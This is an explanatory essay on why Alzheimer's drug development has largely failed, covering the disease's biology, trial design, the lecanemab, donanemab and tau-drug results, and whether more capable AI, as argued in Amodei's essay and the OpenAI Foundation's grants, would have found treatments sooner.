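# Would smarter AI have rescued Alzheimer's drug development?

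## The disease, how its drugs are tested, and what the question means

Alzheimer's disease is a progressive, ultimately fatal brain disease and the most common cause of dementia, a loss of memory and reasoning severe enough to interfere with daily life. The Alzheimer's Association (2026), a US charity, estimates that 7.4 million Americans now live with Alzheimer's dementia. Its yearly report, *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026), attributes 60% to 80% of dementia cases to the disease. Drug companies have spent three decades trying to stop it, but almost every drug failed. The two now on the US market that act on the disease itself, lecanemab and donanemab, slow it only modestly. Whether smarter AI would have changed that record depends on what stood in the way, which takes some biology to explain.

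### Plaques, tangles and lost cells

The two main proteins in Alzheimer's disease are amyloid-beta (amyloid for short) and tau. Amyloid is a fragment that enzymes cut from a longer protein, the amyloid precursor protein (APP). The fragments stick together, forming small soluble clumps and eventually plaques between brain cells. Tau sits inside nerve cells, where it misfolds and forms tangles. As the disease advances, connections between cells fail, the cells die and the brain shrinks.

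These changes happen in a rough order, starting long before symptoms. Researchers know the order best from families with rare mutations that make the disease almost certain. Carriers tend to fall ill at about the age their affected parent did, so researchers can estimate how many years each carrier is from symptoms. The Dominantly Inherited Alzheimer Network has enrolled more than 600 members of such families. In its results, reported in *15 years of longitudinal genetic, clinical, cognitive, imaging, and biochemical measures*, amyloid builds up as much as two decades before symptoms. Tau markers rise and the brain's outer layer thins 10 to 15 years before symptoms. Scores on memory and thinking tests decline after that.

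The timing is less certain for the common form of the disease. *Estimating the time course of biomarker changes in Alzheimer's disease* used scans and cognitive tests from about 3,500 people in two long-running studies. It estimated that the disease takes 20 to 25 years to progress from a first positive amyloid scan to end-stage dementia. For the first 7 to 11 years, called the presymptomatic stage, the disease is present in the brain but the person feels well.

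The fact that amyloid appears first does not prove that it causes Alzheimer's. In early scanning studies, about 30% of cognitively healthy people had a positive amyloid scan (Yadollahikhales and Rojas, 2023, *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer’s Disease*). Some people with plaques never develop dementia, and tangles track symptoms more closely than plaques do.

The inherited form accounts for 1% or less of patients. Symptoms tend to start before 65 and sometimes as early as 30. The mutations are in the gene for APP or in two genes for part of the enzyme that cuts APP, and all of them change either how much amyloid the body makes or which kind. The great majority of patients have the late-onset form, which starts after 65 and has no single known cause. Age is the largest risk factor, and the strongest genetic one is a common variant called APOE-e4. Among people in their late sixties,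 5% to 7% of those without the variant develop dementia by their early to mid-eighties, compared with 31% to 40% of those with two copies.

The amyloid hypothesis is that amyloid build-up starts the chain of events ending in dementia. For the common form of Alzheimer's, it is an inference from the inherited early form. In 1990 John Hardy's laboratory in London found an APP mutation in an English family with early Alzheimer's (Quanta Magazine, *What Causes Alzheimer's?*). Soon afterwards, Hardy and a colleague proposed, as Hardy later put it, that "maybe amyloid is the cause in all cases." The inference is reasonable, but researchers still dispute it. Even Lannfelt, who invented an amyloid drug, accepts in *A light at the end of the tunnel* (2023) that patients with the common form do not clearly make too much amyloid; they may instead be failing to remove it.

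### One drug, from mutation to approval

That drug is lecanemab, and its development also began with a family. In 2001 Lannfelt's group in Sweden found the "Arctic" mutation in relatives with early Alzheimer's. Amyloid with this mutation readily forms protofibrils, soluble strands that form before plaques do. Lannfelt suspected that protofibrils do much of the damage and made them the target, meaning the molecule or process that a drug acts on. Later scans of carriers who had the disease showed no plaques, which he counts as further evidence for the choice. But picking a target so early is risky, because one family's mutation can show that a molecule is able to start the disease, but not that it starts the disease in everyone or that removing it will help a 72-year-old who already has symptoms.

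The next stage is laboratory testing in cells and animals. Mice do not develop plaques on their own, so researchers give them human genes. Lannfelt's colleagues bred mice carrying two human APP mutations and, according to Uppsala University's *The antibody that can slow down Alzheimer’s* (2022), had a mouse antibody by 2005. An antibody is an immune protein that sticks to one particular shape, here the protofibril. In the mice, it lowered protofibril levels in the brain and spinal fluid. This was good evidence that the antibody could reach its target and clear it in a living brain. It did not show whether the antibody would improve a person's thinking, because these mice have only the part of the disease that the added genes cause.

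The researchers then adapted the antibody for use in humans, and lecanemab became a candidate, a particular drug put forward for human trials. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the three phases of these trials in *Step 3*.

Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, in 20 to 100 people over several months. Lecanemab's split 80 patients among several doses, up to 10 milligrams per kilogram every two weeks. According to Alzforum's *Leqembi*, a history of the drug under its brand name, brain swelling and small bleeds were no more common on the drug than on placebo. The trial was too small to reveal the difference in swelling seen in Phase 3, where it occurred in 12.6% of treated patients and 1.7% of the placebo group.

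Phase 2 looks for the right dose and early signs of effect, usually in a few hundred patients, which the FDA considers too few to show whether a drug is beneficial. Lecanemab's phase 2 trial was large, with 856 patients and five dosing schedules, but its result was still unclear. Its endpoint, the measurement chosen in advance to judge the trial, was a composite score of thinking and function at 12 months, and the drug showed no benefit on it. The trial continued to 18 months as planned, and by then the highest dose had cleared up to 93% of brain amyloid and slowed decline on the same score by 30%. But a request from European regulators during the trial had left APOE-e4 carriers unevenly spread between the groups, which gave doubters another explanation for the slower decline.

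Phase 3 trials are meant to settle that kind of argument. Lecanemab's, called Clarity AD, started in March 2019 and gave 1,795 people with early symptoms either the drug or a placebo for 18 months. People on lecanemab declined 27% more slowly than those on placebo.

The FDA first approved lecanemab in January 2023, based on amyloid removal in Phase 2. Amyloid on a scan is a biomarker, a measurable sign of disease, and here the agency accepted it as a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for direct evidence of how patients feel, function or survive. The agency granted full approval in July 2023, once it had the Phase 3 results, 22 years after the discovery of the mutation.

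Even a Phase 3 trial tests only whether one drug, at a particular dose, helps a particular group of patients over a set number of months. When the drug fails, the reason is often unclear. Bapineuzumab, an earlier amyloid antibody, failed in a Phase 3 trial of 1,331 people. Yadollahikhales and Rojas list several possible reasons. The antibody may have removed too little plaque, or the disease may have continued regardless of plaque. The trial may also have included people without amyloid, since it enrolled patients without amyloid scans, and about 30% of people diagnosed with dementia from symptoms alone have no amyloid on a scan. A cleverer chemist could have designed a stronger antibody, and better scanning could have excluded patients without amyloid, but neither would have helped if the disease continues regardless of plaque.

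### What half a point means

The 27% in Clarity AD was measured on the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes, or CDR-SB, the endpoint in many Alzheimer's trials. A doctor interviews the patient and someone close to the patient for about half an hour, then rates six areas. Three concern thinking: memory, a sense of time and place, and the ability to weigh things up and solve problems. The others concern daily life: taking part in the community, running a home and keeping up hobbies, and looking after oneself. Each area gets a score from 0 for no impairment to 3 for severe impairment, so the total runs from 0 to 18. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (2025), in *Alzheimer's disease*, puts the start of mild dementia at 4.5 points, moderate dementia at 9.5 and severe dementia at 16. A score above 0 but below 4.5 counts as mild cognitive impairment.

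A hypothetical patient, a retired bookkeeper of 72, forgets recent events often enough to disrupt her day, so she scores 1 for memory. She is a little unsure of dates, a little slow with money problems, and slightly less active both at her club and at home, so she scores 0.5 in each of those four areas. She washes and dresses without help, so she scores 0 for personal care. Her total is 3, close to the average of about 3.2 at the start of Clarity AD.

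Over 18 months the placebo group worsened by 1.66 points on average and the lecanemab group by 1.21. The difference is 0.45 points, or 27% of the placebo group's decline. If the bookkeeper followed the averages exactly, she would end at about 4.7 without the drug and 4.2 with it. Only the first score is in the range for mild dementia, but that depends on where she started. From a score of 2, she would stay below that range with or without the drug. Assuming she declines at a steady rate, after 18 months on the drug she would be about where she would have been after 13 months without it.

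Tarawneh and Pankratz (2024), in *The search for clarity regarding “clinically meaningful outcomes” in Alzheimer disease*, argue that half a point matters at this stage. In the memory category, it can separate slight forgetfulness from memory loss that interferes with everyday activities. They also stress that 0.45 is an average. Individual scores change in steps of half a point or more, so many treated patients probably gained at least that much while others gained nothing they could notice. The review *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies for Alzheimer’s Disease* gives a higher threshold, about 1 to 2 points, for the smallest change in early disease that a patient or caregiver might notice. That threshold describes change in one person and doesn't apply directly to a difference between two group averages, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. But even the Alzheimer’s Association,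 which supports the drugs, says that people taking them may not notice the short-term benefit.

### Which AI, starting when

Answering "Would smarter AI have rescued Alzheimer's drug development?" requires specifying the AI, the date it arrives and the resources it has.

"Smarter AI" could mean three things here. AI as reader reasons over existing evidence. It might notice that a hypothesis is weak, suggest a neglected target or object to a trial's design, but it doesn't make molecules or run experiments. AI as designer produces molecules for a target that someone else has chosen. This could help with antibodies such as lecanemab. Lannfelt estimates that around 0.1% to 0.2% of an antibody in the bloodstream reaches the brain or spinal fluid, so a molecule that got in more easily would be a real improvement if the target was right. AI as researcher does both and also decides which experiments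 to run, learns from the results and plans the next round. It can choose better experiments, but it can't make patients decline faster so that an 18-month trial ends in six months.

All three appear in current plans. Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer's* describes more than $100 million in grants from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. Some of the money is for interpreting patient data and some is for designing proteins. Some also funds a cycle in which scientists disturb human tissue models, measure what happens, and use the results to improve an AI model that informs the next experiments.

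The start date matters because the data changed so much. An AI reader switched on in 1995 could have drawn on the APP mutation, the amyloid hypothesis and a stock of autopsy findings, but it could not have determined which living patients had plaques. Doctors diagnosed the disease from symptoms, using criteria from 1984, and only an autopsy could confirm it. An AI designer would have been even more limited, because today's protein-design tools learn from large collections of solved protein structures, and those collections were small in 1995.

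By 2005 researchers had more evidence, but it was harder to interpret. They had been able to scan the brain for amyloid for a few years. A vaccine had cleared plaques in mice, but the first human trial of that approach had stopped after about 6% of the treated patients developed inflammation of the brain. Researchers made the mouse version of lecanemab that year, so a designer arriving in 2005 would have found the central invention for this one drug already made.

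If smarter AI had arrived in 2015, it could also have drawn on the first large Phase 3 failures, including bapineuzumab's, and the discovery that many trial participants had no amyloid to remove. Formal diagnostic criteria had begun to include biomarkers, but there were still no blood tests (the FDA cleared the first in 2025) and no Phase 3 successes. Lecanemab was already in Phase 2, so AI could have sped up little except the trials themselves.

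A present-day model was trained on reports that lecanemab worked and bapineuzumab did not, so hindsight contaminates its opinion on what researchers should have done in 1995. The fair version of the question gives the AI only what existed at its start date, plus whatever people or the AI itself learned afterwards, and leaves money, patients and regulation as they were. It also has to specify the AI's level of ability, because an argument that works for a system vastly more intelligent than the best of 2026 may fail for one about as capable as those. "Rescued" could mean either getting a drug like lecanemab sooner or getting a much better one.

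There are four possible explanations for the poor record. The field may have spent most of its effort on amyloid when it should have looked elsewhere. Animal tests may have misled researchers, with human trials taking years to reveal the mistakes. The trials may have mixed patients with different diseases, or at different stages, so that drugs that helped some of them looked useless overall. Or, by the time symptoms appear, the damage may be too far along, or have too many causes, for any one drug to do much. Several of these could be true, and intelligence would help with some far more than with others.

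People who forecast the effects of AI care about Alzheimer's because much of their disagreement is about the returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task goes when those doing it are smarter and everything else stays the same. These returns are usually hard to study, because a field that made little progress may have lacked money or talent. Alzheimer's research had both. A drug that worked would have had millions of buyers, funders put in billions of dollars, and one scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine described the field as "bursting at the seams" with able scientists. If they failed because the problem was too hard for human minds, then AI that surpasses those minds could bring many new treatments, and this would support forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Greater intelligence would have helped much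 less if they failed because they had to wait for mice to age and patients to decline. Trefethen calls the disease "a clear test" of what AI can do for health. But people chose this test because no one had yet succeeded at it, while deaths from heart disease and infections were falling without AI's help, so it is risky to generalize from Alzheimer's to the rest of medicine.

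## The trial record from the 1990s to 2026

Between 1993 and 2003 the FDA approved five drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Four of them (tacrine, donepezil, rivastigmine and galantamine) slow the breakdown of acetylcholine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another. The fifth, memantine, partly blocks a receptor for another such chemical, glutamate. All five ease symptoms for a while but do not slow the underlying disease. The next approval came in 2021, and that drug has since left the market.

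### How many drugs failed

The failure rate usually cited for Alzheimer's drugs is 99.6%. Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer’s disease drug-development pipeline*, calculated it from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of trials. They found 413 Alzheimer's trials of 244 compounds from 2002 to 2012. After they excluded 14 compounds still in Phase 3, 230 remained. Only memantine had won approval, a success rate of about 0.4%.

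This method probably makes the record look worse than it was. Cummings and colleagues excluded compounds still being tested in Phase 3 but not those in Phases 1 and 2, so many drugs count as failures only because their testing had not ended. Lecanemab was in Phase 1 during those years, so the 229 "failures" presumably include a drug that is now on sale. The period also excludes the first four drugs the FDA approved, because it begins just after their approval. But registration became compulsory only in 2007, and the register lists only 5 Alzheimer's trials for 2002 and 72 for 2009, so some early failures are probably missing.

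The figure also mixes two kinds of drug. The largest group of trials, about 37%, tested drugs such as memantine, which are meant to improve thinking without changing the disease. Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, misreads 99.6% as the failure rate for disease-modifying drugs. No disease-modifying drug in the 2014 count had beaten placebo on its main endpoint, so their failure rate was 100%.

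A later paper, *The costs of developing treatments for Alzheimer's disease* (Cummings, Goldman and colleagues, 2021), followed 235 drugs from 1995 to June 2021. Companies had dropped 117 and won approval for six, while 112 were still in development. Excluding those 112, 95% failed. Guth cites another count, starting in 2003, of 98 failures and two successes, aducanumab and oligomannate (which was approved in China). The 95% figure is the fairest of the three because it includes only drugs with known outcomes, but five of its six successes treat symptoms.

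Drugs aimed at other targets have done no better than those aimed at amyloid. Guth sorted 497 Phase 2 and 3 trials that ended between 2010 and May 2026 and found that 153 targeted amyloid, 23 targeted tau and 321 targeted something else. Recent failures in the last group include simufilam, which binds the structural protein filamin A, and AL002, which stimulates the brain's immune cells. AL002 reached its target but had no effect on symptoms or disease markers.

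At the start of 2026, 192 trials were testing 158 drugs, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer’s Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026). Two years earlier, 164 trials were testing 127 drugs, according to UNLV (2026), the university where Cummings works. Over ten years, the share of drugs targeting amyloid fell from a third to about a fifth, while the share targeting tau rose from 6% to about a fifth. It will take years to learn how many of the 158 drugs work.

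### What companies spent

In the study that gave the 95% failure rate, Cummings and colleagues also estimated that private spending on human trials totaled $42.5 billion between 1995 and mid-2021. They calculated this without the companies' accounts, by assigning each drug a fixed cost based on the furthest phase it reached and adding up the costs. In 2021 dollars, they assigned $79 million to a drug that got no further than Phase 1, $141 million to one that stopped at Phase 2 and $462 million to one that entered Phase 3.

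The total is a rough estimate. The method assigns the same cost to a drug with one Phase 3 trial as to a drug with ten, and donepezil, rivastigmine and galantamine had 29 such trials between them. The total also leaves out laboratory work and public money, which came to about $13 billion from the US National Institutes of Health alone after 2008. Biogen, which developed aducanumab and shares in lecanemab, paid for the study and employed two of its four authors. Even if the total is off by a third, the search was expensive. About 57% of the money went on Phase 3, the most expensive stage, which was also where companies usually learned that a drug did not work.

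### Twelve landmark drugs

The year below is that of the main result or, for donepezil and memantine, of US approval.

| Drug | Year | Target | People in trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donepezil | 1996 | Breakdown of acetylcholine | 473 | Small gain on thinking tests |
| AN-1792 (vaccine) | 2002 | Amyloid | 372 | Stopped after cases of brain inflammation |
| Memantine | 2003 | Glutamate receptor | 252 | Slightly slower decline in later disease |
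| Semagacestat | 2010 | Gamma-secretase, an enzyme that helps make amyloid | 1,537 | Patients did worse than on placebo |
| Bapineuzumab | 2012 | Amyloid | 1,331 | No benefit |
| Solanezumab | 2016 | Amyloid | 2,129 | Missed its endpoint |
| Verubecestat | 2017 | BACE, another enzyme that helps make amyloid | 1,958 | Stopped early for lack of benefit |
| Aducanumab | 2019 | Amyloid | 3,285 in two trials | 22% slower decline in one trial, none in the other |
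| Gosuranemab | 2021 | Tau | 654 | No benefit |
| Lecanemab | 2022 | Amyloid | 1,795 | 27% slower decline |
| Donanemab | 2023 | Amyloid | 1,736 | 29% slower decline |
| Semaglutide | 2025 | GLP-1 receptor, a diabetes target | 3,808 in two trials | No slowing |

The trials grew larger and longer because the goal changed from relieving symptoms to slowing the disease. A drug for symptoms can raise test scores within months. A drug that slows the disease shows its effect only as the placebo group gets worse, which takes longer, and the difference is small, so the trial needs many more people. In the 2014 analysis by Cummings and colleagues, the average Phase 3 trial of a drug to improve thinking had 314 patients and lasted 35 weeks, compared with 1,322 patients and 139 weeks for antibodies and vaccines.

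### The three antibodies that won approval

Aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab all clear amyloid plaques. Their makers tested them in people who had early symptoms and confirmed amyloid in the brain.

Biogen ran two Phase 3 trials of aducanumab, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with the same design. Participants received monthly infusions of a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months. In March 2019 an interim analysis predicted that both trials would fail, and Biogen stopped them. Seven months later the company reversed its position, because more data had come in after the cut-off for that analysis. People on the high dose had declined by 0.39 CDR-SB points (22%) less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but by 0.03 points more in ENGAGE.

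Biogen explained that a rule change partway through had let more people have the full dose, and that EMERGE had benefited more because it enrolled more slowly. This is plausible, but the analysis was devised after the results were known, so it can suggest an effect but not establish one. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The agency approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, on the grounds that it removed amyloid. About 35% of people on the high dose had brain swelling on scans, compared with about 3% on placebo. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

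The evidence for lecanemab is much cleaner. Clarity AD met its primary endpoint (the difference of 0.45 points, or 27%, described earlier), and the other main measures of thinking and daily function also favored the drug. Besides the swelling, 17% of treated patients had small brain bleeds, compared with 9% on placebo, and about a quarter reacted to the infusions. Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, but some patients in the trial's extension died after larger bleeds. The risk depends heavily on genes, with swelling in about a third of treated patients who had two copies of APOE-e4 and about 5% of those who had none. The people most likely to get the disease are therefore also the most likely to be harmed by the drug.

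Donanemab sticks to a form of amyloid found in established plaques. Patients have an infusion every four weeks and can stop once their plaques are gone. Its Phase 3 trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, lasted 76 weeks and used tau scans as well as amyloid scans. Across all participants, people on the drug declined 0.70 points less than those on placebo, or 29% less. Among those with low or medium levels of tau, the difference was 0.67 points, or 36%. The percentage is larger even though the difference in points is smaller, because people with less tau declined more slowly on placebo.

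Donanemab and lecanemab slowed decline by nearly the same proportion. Donanemab's 0.70-point benefit does not make it the better drug, because its placebo group worsened by 2.42 points, compared with 1.66 in Clarity AD, the lecanemab trial. Brain swelling occurred in 24% of patients on donanemab and 2% on placebo, and about 6% of treated patients had symptoms from it. The investigators linked three deaths to the drug. The FDA approved donanemab in July 2024.

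### The dispute over whether the benefit matters

In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, released *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*. In this review, Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues (2026) combined 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants. To compare results across different scales, they divided each difference between drug and placebo by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. At 18 months the benefit was 0.11 standard deviations on a test of thinking and 0.12 on CDR-SB. They called these effects "trivial" and the effect on daily function "small at best". The drugs also caused about 107 extra cases of brain swelling per 1,000 people. The reviewers concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to help patients meaningfully,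 and that research should turn to other mechanisms.

Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the Cochrane review, mainly because it pooled trials of different drugs. Twelve of the 17 trials tested drugs that had missed their endpoints and three tested aducanumab, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026). That leaves one trial each of lecanemab and donanemab. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's Disease*, Bart De Strooper of University College London said that mixing these two drugs with the failures "turns therapeutic progress into statistical noise". John Hardy, who helped to propose the amyloid hypothesis, said in the same piece that the successful drugs remove amyloid and the unsuccessful ones do not. He has consulted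 for the companies behind lecanemab and donanemab.

Snyder, Tampi and colleagues (2026) made the objection formally in *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws* and added that some of the trials predated biomarkers that could confirm who had the disease. Hardy and De Strooper are among the 37 authors, so the paper partly repeats their own criticism.

They are right about the pooling. Several of the seven antibodies removed little amyloid, so an average over all of them cannot show whether removing amyloid helps, and it is even weaker evidence about lecanemab. But the approved drugs may still do too little. Lecanemab's benefit alone is 0.45 points and donanemab's is 0.70, both below the 1 to 2 points that one review gave as the smallest change a patient or caregiver might notice. Nonino and colleagues also point out that in the successful trials, swelling and other side effects may have revealed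 to some patients and doctors who was on the drug. That could have biased the results, because CDR-SB depends on what people report in an interview.

Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London, defended the review's conclusion in the Science Media Centre collection. He put the benefits in the individual trials at around 2% of the range of the scales. Lecanemab's 0.45-point benefit on the 18-point CDR-SB is 2.5% of the range. This is the same result as the 27% slowing of decline, but it sounds far worse, and much of the argument depends on which number is used.

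On Howard's measure, even a drug that stopped the disease completely on the first day could spare patients only the points that the placebo group lost. People often put this ceiling at about 1.5 points over 18 months. It was 1.66 in Clarity AD, about 1.6 and 1.7 in the two aducanumab trials, and 2.42 in the donanemab trial. In Clarity AD, such a drug would have spared patients a loss of about 9% of the scale. A drug there would have had to slow decline by 60% to reach a threshold of 1 point, and no amount of slowing could have reached 2 points.

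Guth cites a 2025 analysis by Lanctôt and colleagues, which similarly found that even completely halting decline in mild dementia would fall short of the published thresholds on CDR-SB. Guth uses this to cast doubt on the approved drugs, but it is a better argument against using those thresholds to judge an 18-month trial, since a drug that halted decline would miss them just as a useless one would. That doesn't show that lecanemab's 0.45-point benefit is worth the infusions, the scans and the risk of bleeding. Lecanemab achieved about a quarter of the possible benefit, and the remaining three quarters amounted to only about 1.2 points. The ceiling on benefit does not apply to a drug that restores lost abilities, and it rises if the trial runs for longer.

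If the drugs change the course of the disease, people who started 18 months earlier should keep their lead over people who switched from placebo. Howard said that emerging data show no difference between the two groups after three years, which would suggest that the drugs only relieve symptoms. Susan Kohlhaas of the charity Alzheimer's Research UK read the newer evidence as showing modest benefits that last.

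In November 2026 lecanemab's makers reported five-year data. Continuous treatment cut the risk of moving to the next stage of the disease by 36%, according to pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026). The comparison group was people followed in separate studies of untreated disease, not a placebo group. Patients who stay on a drug for five years are likely to tolerate it and be doing well, so some of the 36% may reflect which patients stayed on treatment rather than the drug's effect.

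### Tau drugs and the newest results

Tau tracks symptoms more closely than amyloid does, so many researchers had higher hopes for drugs against it. The first large attempts used antibodies meant to catch tau outside nerve cells as it spreads between them. Gosuranemab bound tau in the spinal fluid of people with early disease but did not slow their decline. Semorinemab, in a trial of 457 people, and tilavonemab, in a trial of 453, did no better. Johnson & Johnson stopped its trial of another tau antibody, posdinemab, in November 2025. These antibodies may have failed because most tau is inside cells, where antibodies have little access to it.

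Diranersen is an antisense oligonucleotide, a short synthetic strand that works inside cells, where it attaches to the genetic message for tau so that they make less of the protein. Doctors inject it into the spinal fluid. Biogen tested several dosing schedules against placebo in CELIA, a Phase 2 trial, and released the first results in July 2026. At week 76, people given 60 mg twice a year had declined 26% less on CDR-SB than the placebo group. Bell (2026), in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs*, called the trial the clearest evidence yet that medicines of this kind might improve cognition.

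However, CELIA missed its primary endpoint, as the neurologist Hanul Bhandari points out in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026). Higher doses also worked less well than 60 mg. If lowering tau helps, lowering it further would normally help at least as much. There may be a biological reason it didn't, but chance is a simpler explanation, because when a trial tests several doses, the best of them will usually look better than it really is.

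Biogen presented the two-year results in November 2026 at CTAD, the field's main conference on clinical trials. By week 96 the 60 mg dose's advantage had grown to 38% slower decline, or 1.09 points. That is more than twice lecanemab's gain in points, but the two gains aren't directly comparable. These figures imply that the comparison group lost about 2.9 points, far more than the placebo group in Clarity AD, partly because the follow-up was longer. The percentage slowing is also larger than lecanemab's, but by a smaller margin.

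The last 20 weeks are weaker evidence than the first 76, because they come from an extension in which participants knew they were getting the drug. Some of the original placebo group had received a dose by then, which would tend to shrink the difference, while knowing who had been treated longest could have enlarged it. Still, diranersen lowered tau in spinal fluid and on brain scans, and a drug that slows the disease should produce a growing difference. The results justify the Phase 3 trial that Biogen plans to start in 2027, but they do not yet show that lowering tau slows the disease.

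Another trial reported at CTAD, a Phase 3 study of 1,535 people, tested AriBio's AR1001, a daily pill that widens blood vessels. The trial missed its main endpoint because the drug did only slightly better than placebo over 52 weeks, a difference small enough to be chance. The company highlighted participants taking no other Alzheimer's drug, whose decline was 31% slower, pharmaphorum reports. That percentage is larger than lecanemab's in Clarity AD, but it comes from a subgroup of a trial that failed overall. AriBio plans to ask the FDA whether the data could still support approval.

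## The case that more intelligence would have found a treatment sooner

By mid-2021 companies had spent an estimated $42.5 billion on human trials of Alzheimer's drugs without finding one that stops the disease. One explanation is that the field lacked ideas more than money, and that smarter researchers would have had better ideas sooner. Dario Amodei argues for this in detail in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and used to do research in biology and neuroscience, so he has relevant experience and a commercial interest in the answer.

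Amodei was predicting what AI will do for medicine, but his main evidence is how biologists made past discoveries, so his reasoning also applies to what AI would have done in 1995. The AI he imagines is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work for weeks on its own. It runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment remotely and tell people which experiments to do.

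### What limits intelligence

Amodei doesn't think such a system would cure everything at once. He borrows an idea from economics to explain why. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a field that is short of something other than intelligence gains little from more of it. He lists five factors that could limit a very intelligent system.

One limit is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals take time to develop and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are also so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them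 only slightly better than people can now. Human rules, such as the legal requirements for drug trials, cause further delay, and no one can get around the laws of physics.

Most of this list applies to Alzheimer's research. Scientists have to wait for mice to age and patients to decline, and for years they could not see amyloid in a living brain.

Amodei accepts that these limits would hold AI back at first, but he expects them to loosen. Smarter researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or invent an instrument that collects the missing data. He makes the same point against the common objection that AI can analyze data but can't produce more of it. The AI he has in mind is a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments and invents new methods.

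### Why better tools might have come sooner

Amodei's central claim is that biology advances mainly through a few major discoveries. He guesses that there is about one a year and that together they account for more than half of all progress. Many are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include advanced microscopes, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. He therefore forecasts up to a century of biological progress within a decade.

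He gives three reasons. First, a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Second, many discoveries came years after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Third, the successful projects were often small, or were afterthoughts that few people considered promising, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money. He adds that many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a larger supply of able researchers could pursue them at the same time.

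There is some evidence that drug companies overlook many possible targets. *The Clinical Trials Puzzle*, a paper whose abstract Rinesi quotes in a newsletter, analyzed records of 356,403 trials from four decades. More than 96% focused on targets that someone had already tested, and the drugs acted on only 12% of the network of interacting molecules in human cells. Companies may return to a target because it works, but that explanation is weaker in Alzheimer's, where almost nothing worked. Still, Guth counted 321 Alzheimer's trials aimed at something other than amyloid or tau, so companies did look elsewhere.

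On their podcast, *Hard Drugs*, Dattani and Trefethen describe an overlooked idea that started in an Alzheimer's trial. In the 1990s, researchers tested a drug called xanomeline on Alzheimer's patients. It didn't seem to slow their cognitive decline, but it reduced hallucinations and delusions, so researchers tried it for schizophrenia. It caused so much vomiting and stomach pain in those patients that they shelved it. Xanomeline acts on receptors in both the brain and the gut. Researchers eventually combined it with trospium, an older drug that blocks those receptors outside the brain, and the FDA approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024. An AI that knew the pharmacology of both drugs could plausibly have suggested the pairing years earlier. Trefethen says that whenever someone finds a new use for an old drug, he wonders why nobody thought of it before. But researchers discovered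 xanomeline's effect on hallucinations unexpectedly, by giving the drug to patients rather than by reasoning.

### What Amodei and the OpenAI Foundation say about Alzheimer's

In his brief comments on Alzheimer's, Amodei writes that scientists have struggled to find the cause, which somehow involves amyloid, and that the details seem very complex. He is optimistic because he thinks measurement tools that better isolate individual biological effects could solve this kind of problem. He sees a good chance of preventing the disease by relatively simple means once scientists understand it. He also warns that existing damage may be very difficult to reverse, and ranks Alzheimer's with cancer as harder than heart disease or diabetes.

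Amodei gives no reason to expect prevention to be simple, and his warning about damage raises a problem. If the damage is hard to reverse, treatment has to start before symptoms appear. He thinks a very effective drug could get through development in about a year, but people treated that early may be many years from any symptoms the drug could prevent.

Trefethen made a related argument for the OpenAI Foundation in April 2026, when it announced its Alzheimer's grants. He argues that the disease has no single cause. Genetic risks, misfolded proteins, inflammation and failing connections between nerve cells affect one another over decades, in an organ that is hard to study and hard to reach with drugs. He calls the disease "a good fit for AI" because he thinks AI can make sense of these interactions by reasoning across symptoms, biomarkers and drug screens together.

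The grants, worth more than $100 million in all, were for six research institutions. Local News Matters reported that they were part of a $1 billion plan that also covers other life sciences, the economic impact of AI and community programs. The Alzheimer's program has five lines of work:

- The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in Palo Alto, is making a "causal map" of the disease. It grows organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue, and exposes them to combinations of genetic, immune and metabolic changes. According to Arc Institute's *Arc's Alzheimer’s Disease Initiative*, the aim is to find points where many causes converge, because those would make the best targets.
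- The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington uses AI to design new molecules. Neuroscientists, including a group at Mass General Brigham in Boston, help to test such designs in the laboratory.
- Other grants support open datasets on what drugs do in the body and how the disease progresses. Some of this may be data that biotech companies have so far kept to themselves.
- The University of California, San Francisco, is looking for new biomarkers to improve diagnosis and the running of trials.
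- The Foundation also wants to test cheap treatments that are no longer under patent, such as lithium orotate and the older shingles vaccine, and to use AI on anonymous patient records and experiences that people report online.

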